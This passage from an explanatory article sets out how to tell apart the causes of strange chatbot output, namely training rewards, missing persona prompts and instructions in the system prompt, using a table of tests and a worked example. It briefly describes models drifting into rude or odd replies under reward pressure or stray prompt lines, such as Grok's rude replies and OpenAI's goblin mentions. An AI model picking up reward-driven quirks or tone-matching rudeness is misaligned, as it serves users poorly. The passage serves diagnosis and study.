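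Barlow's other suggestion, that ChatGPT was matching the tone of an emotional and informal chat, is more plausible. "God damn" and strong opinions about the characters are similar to the cues that preceded many of Grok's rude replies. But a reward for a more conversational style or a new line in ChatGPT's prompt could have the same result, and Barlow says he doesn't know whether the change was deliberate. The next step would be to run the same conversation many times on the current and previous models, with both his settings and the default ones. OpenAI's goblin investigation also began with complaints and one researcher's impression, but the company could then count words across all its traffic.

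### Telling the causes apart

A reward, a missing prompt and a bad instruction can all produce the same strange sentence, but they leave different traces.

| Cause | Where the fault appears | Test | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Under many different prompts, often in later models too | Compare the rewards for answers with and without the feature, then train without that reward | Word counts by model and setting, reward scores, training examples |
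| Missing persona prompt | In one product, when the software leaves the prompt out | Restore the prompt and ask again | The full request sent to the model on each turn |
| Instruction in the prompt | From the time of a change until someone reverses it | Remove one line at a time and replay the conversation | A dated log of the prompt and of any software that adds to it |

For the last two causes, the investigator needs the prompt that the model actually received. Paul's persona file was intact throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Grok's old instructions came from an update to other software, so they would not have appeared in the intended prompt. Even an accurate copy goes out of date quickly. Grok's public prompt included the words "You're okay with vulgarity" until xAI removed them on 15 July 2025. A person who saw Grok swear on the 14th and tried to reproduce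 it on the 16th would have been testing different instructions. Neumann and colleagues report that most companies keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. They warn that users may therefore mistake the effect of a prompt for a trait of the model.

The causes can also combine. The Nerdy prompt and the Nerdy reward both encouraged mentions of goblins, and Paul's persona failed when a heartbeat arrived after the prompt had been lost. Even if removing one cause stops the fault, others may have contributed to it.

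If a simulated bank manager says "no cap", the easiest first step is to check the request log for whether the persona prompt was present on that turn and whether another instruction asked for a casual or engaging tone. A researcher can then replay the conversation 50 times, with the prompt restored or the suspect line removed, to see whether the slang becomes rarer. If it does not, the researcher can rewrite the interviewer's lines in formal English, to test whether the model was copying them, and then try other personas and an earlier version of the model. Slang that appears in unrelated personas and only in the newer version would suggest that training was the cause. Only the developer could then find the reward or examples responsible, but anyone who had kept old transcripts could count the slang words in them.
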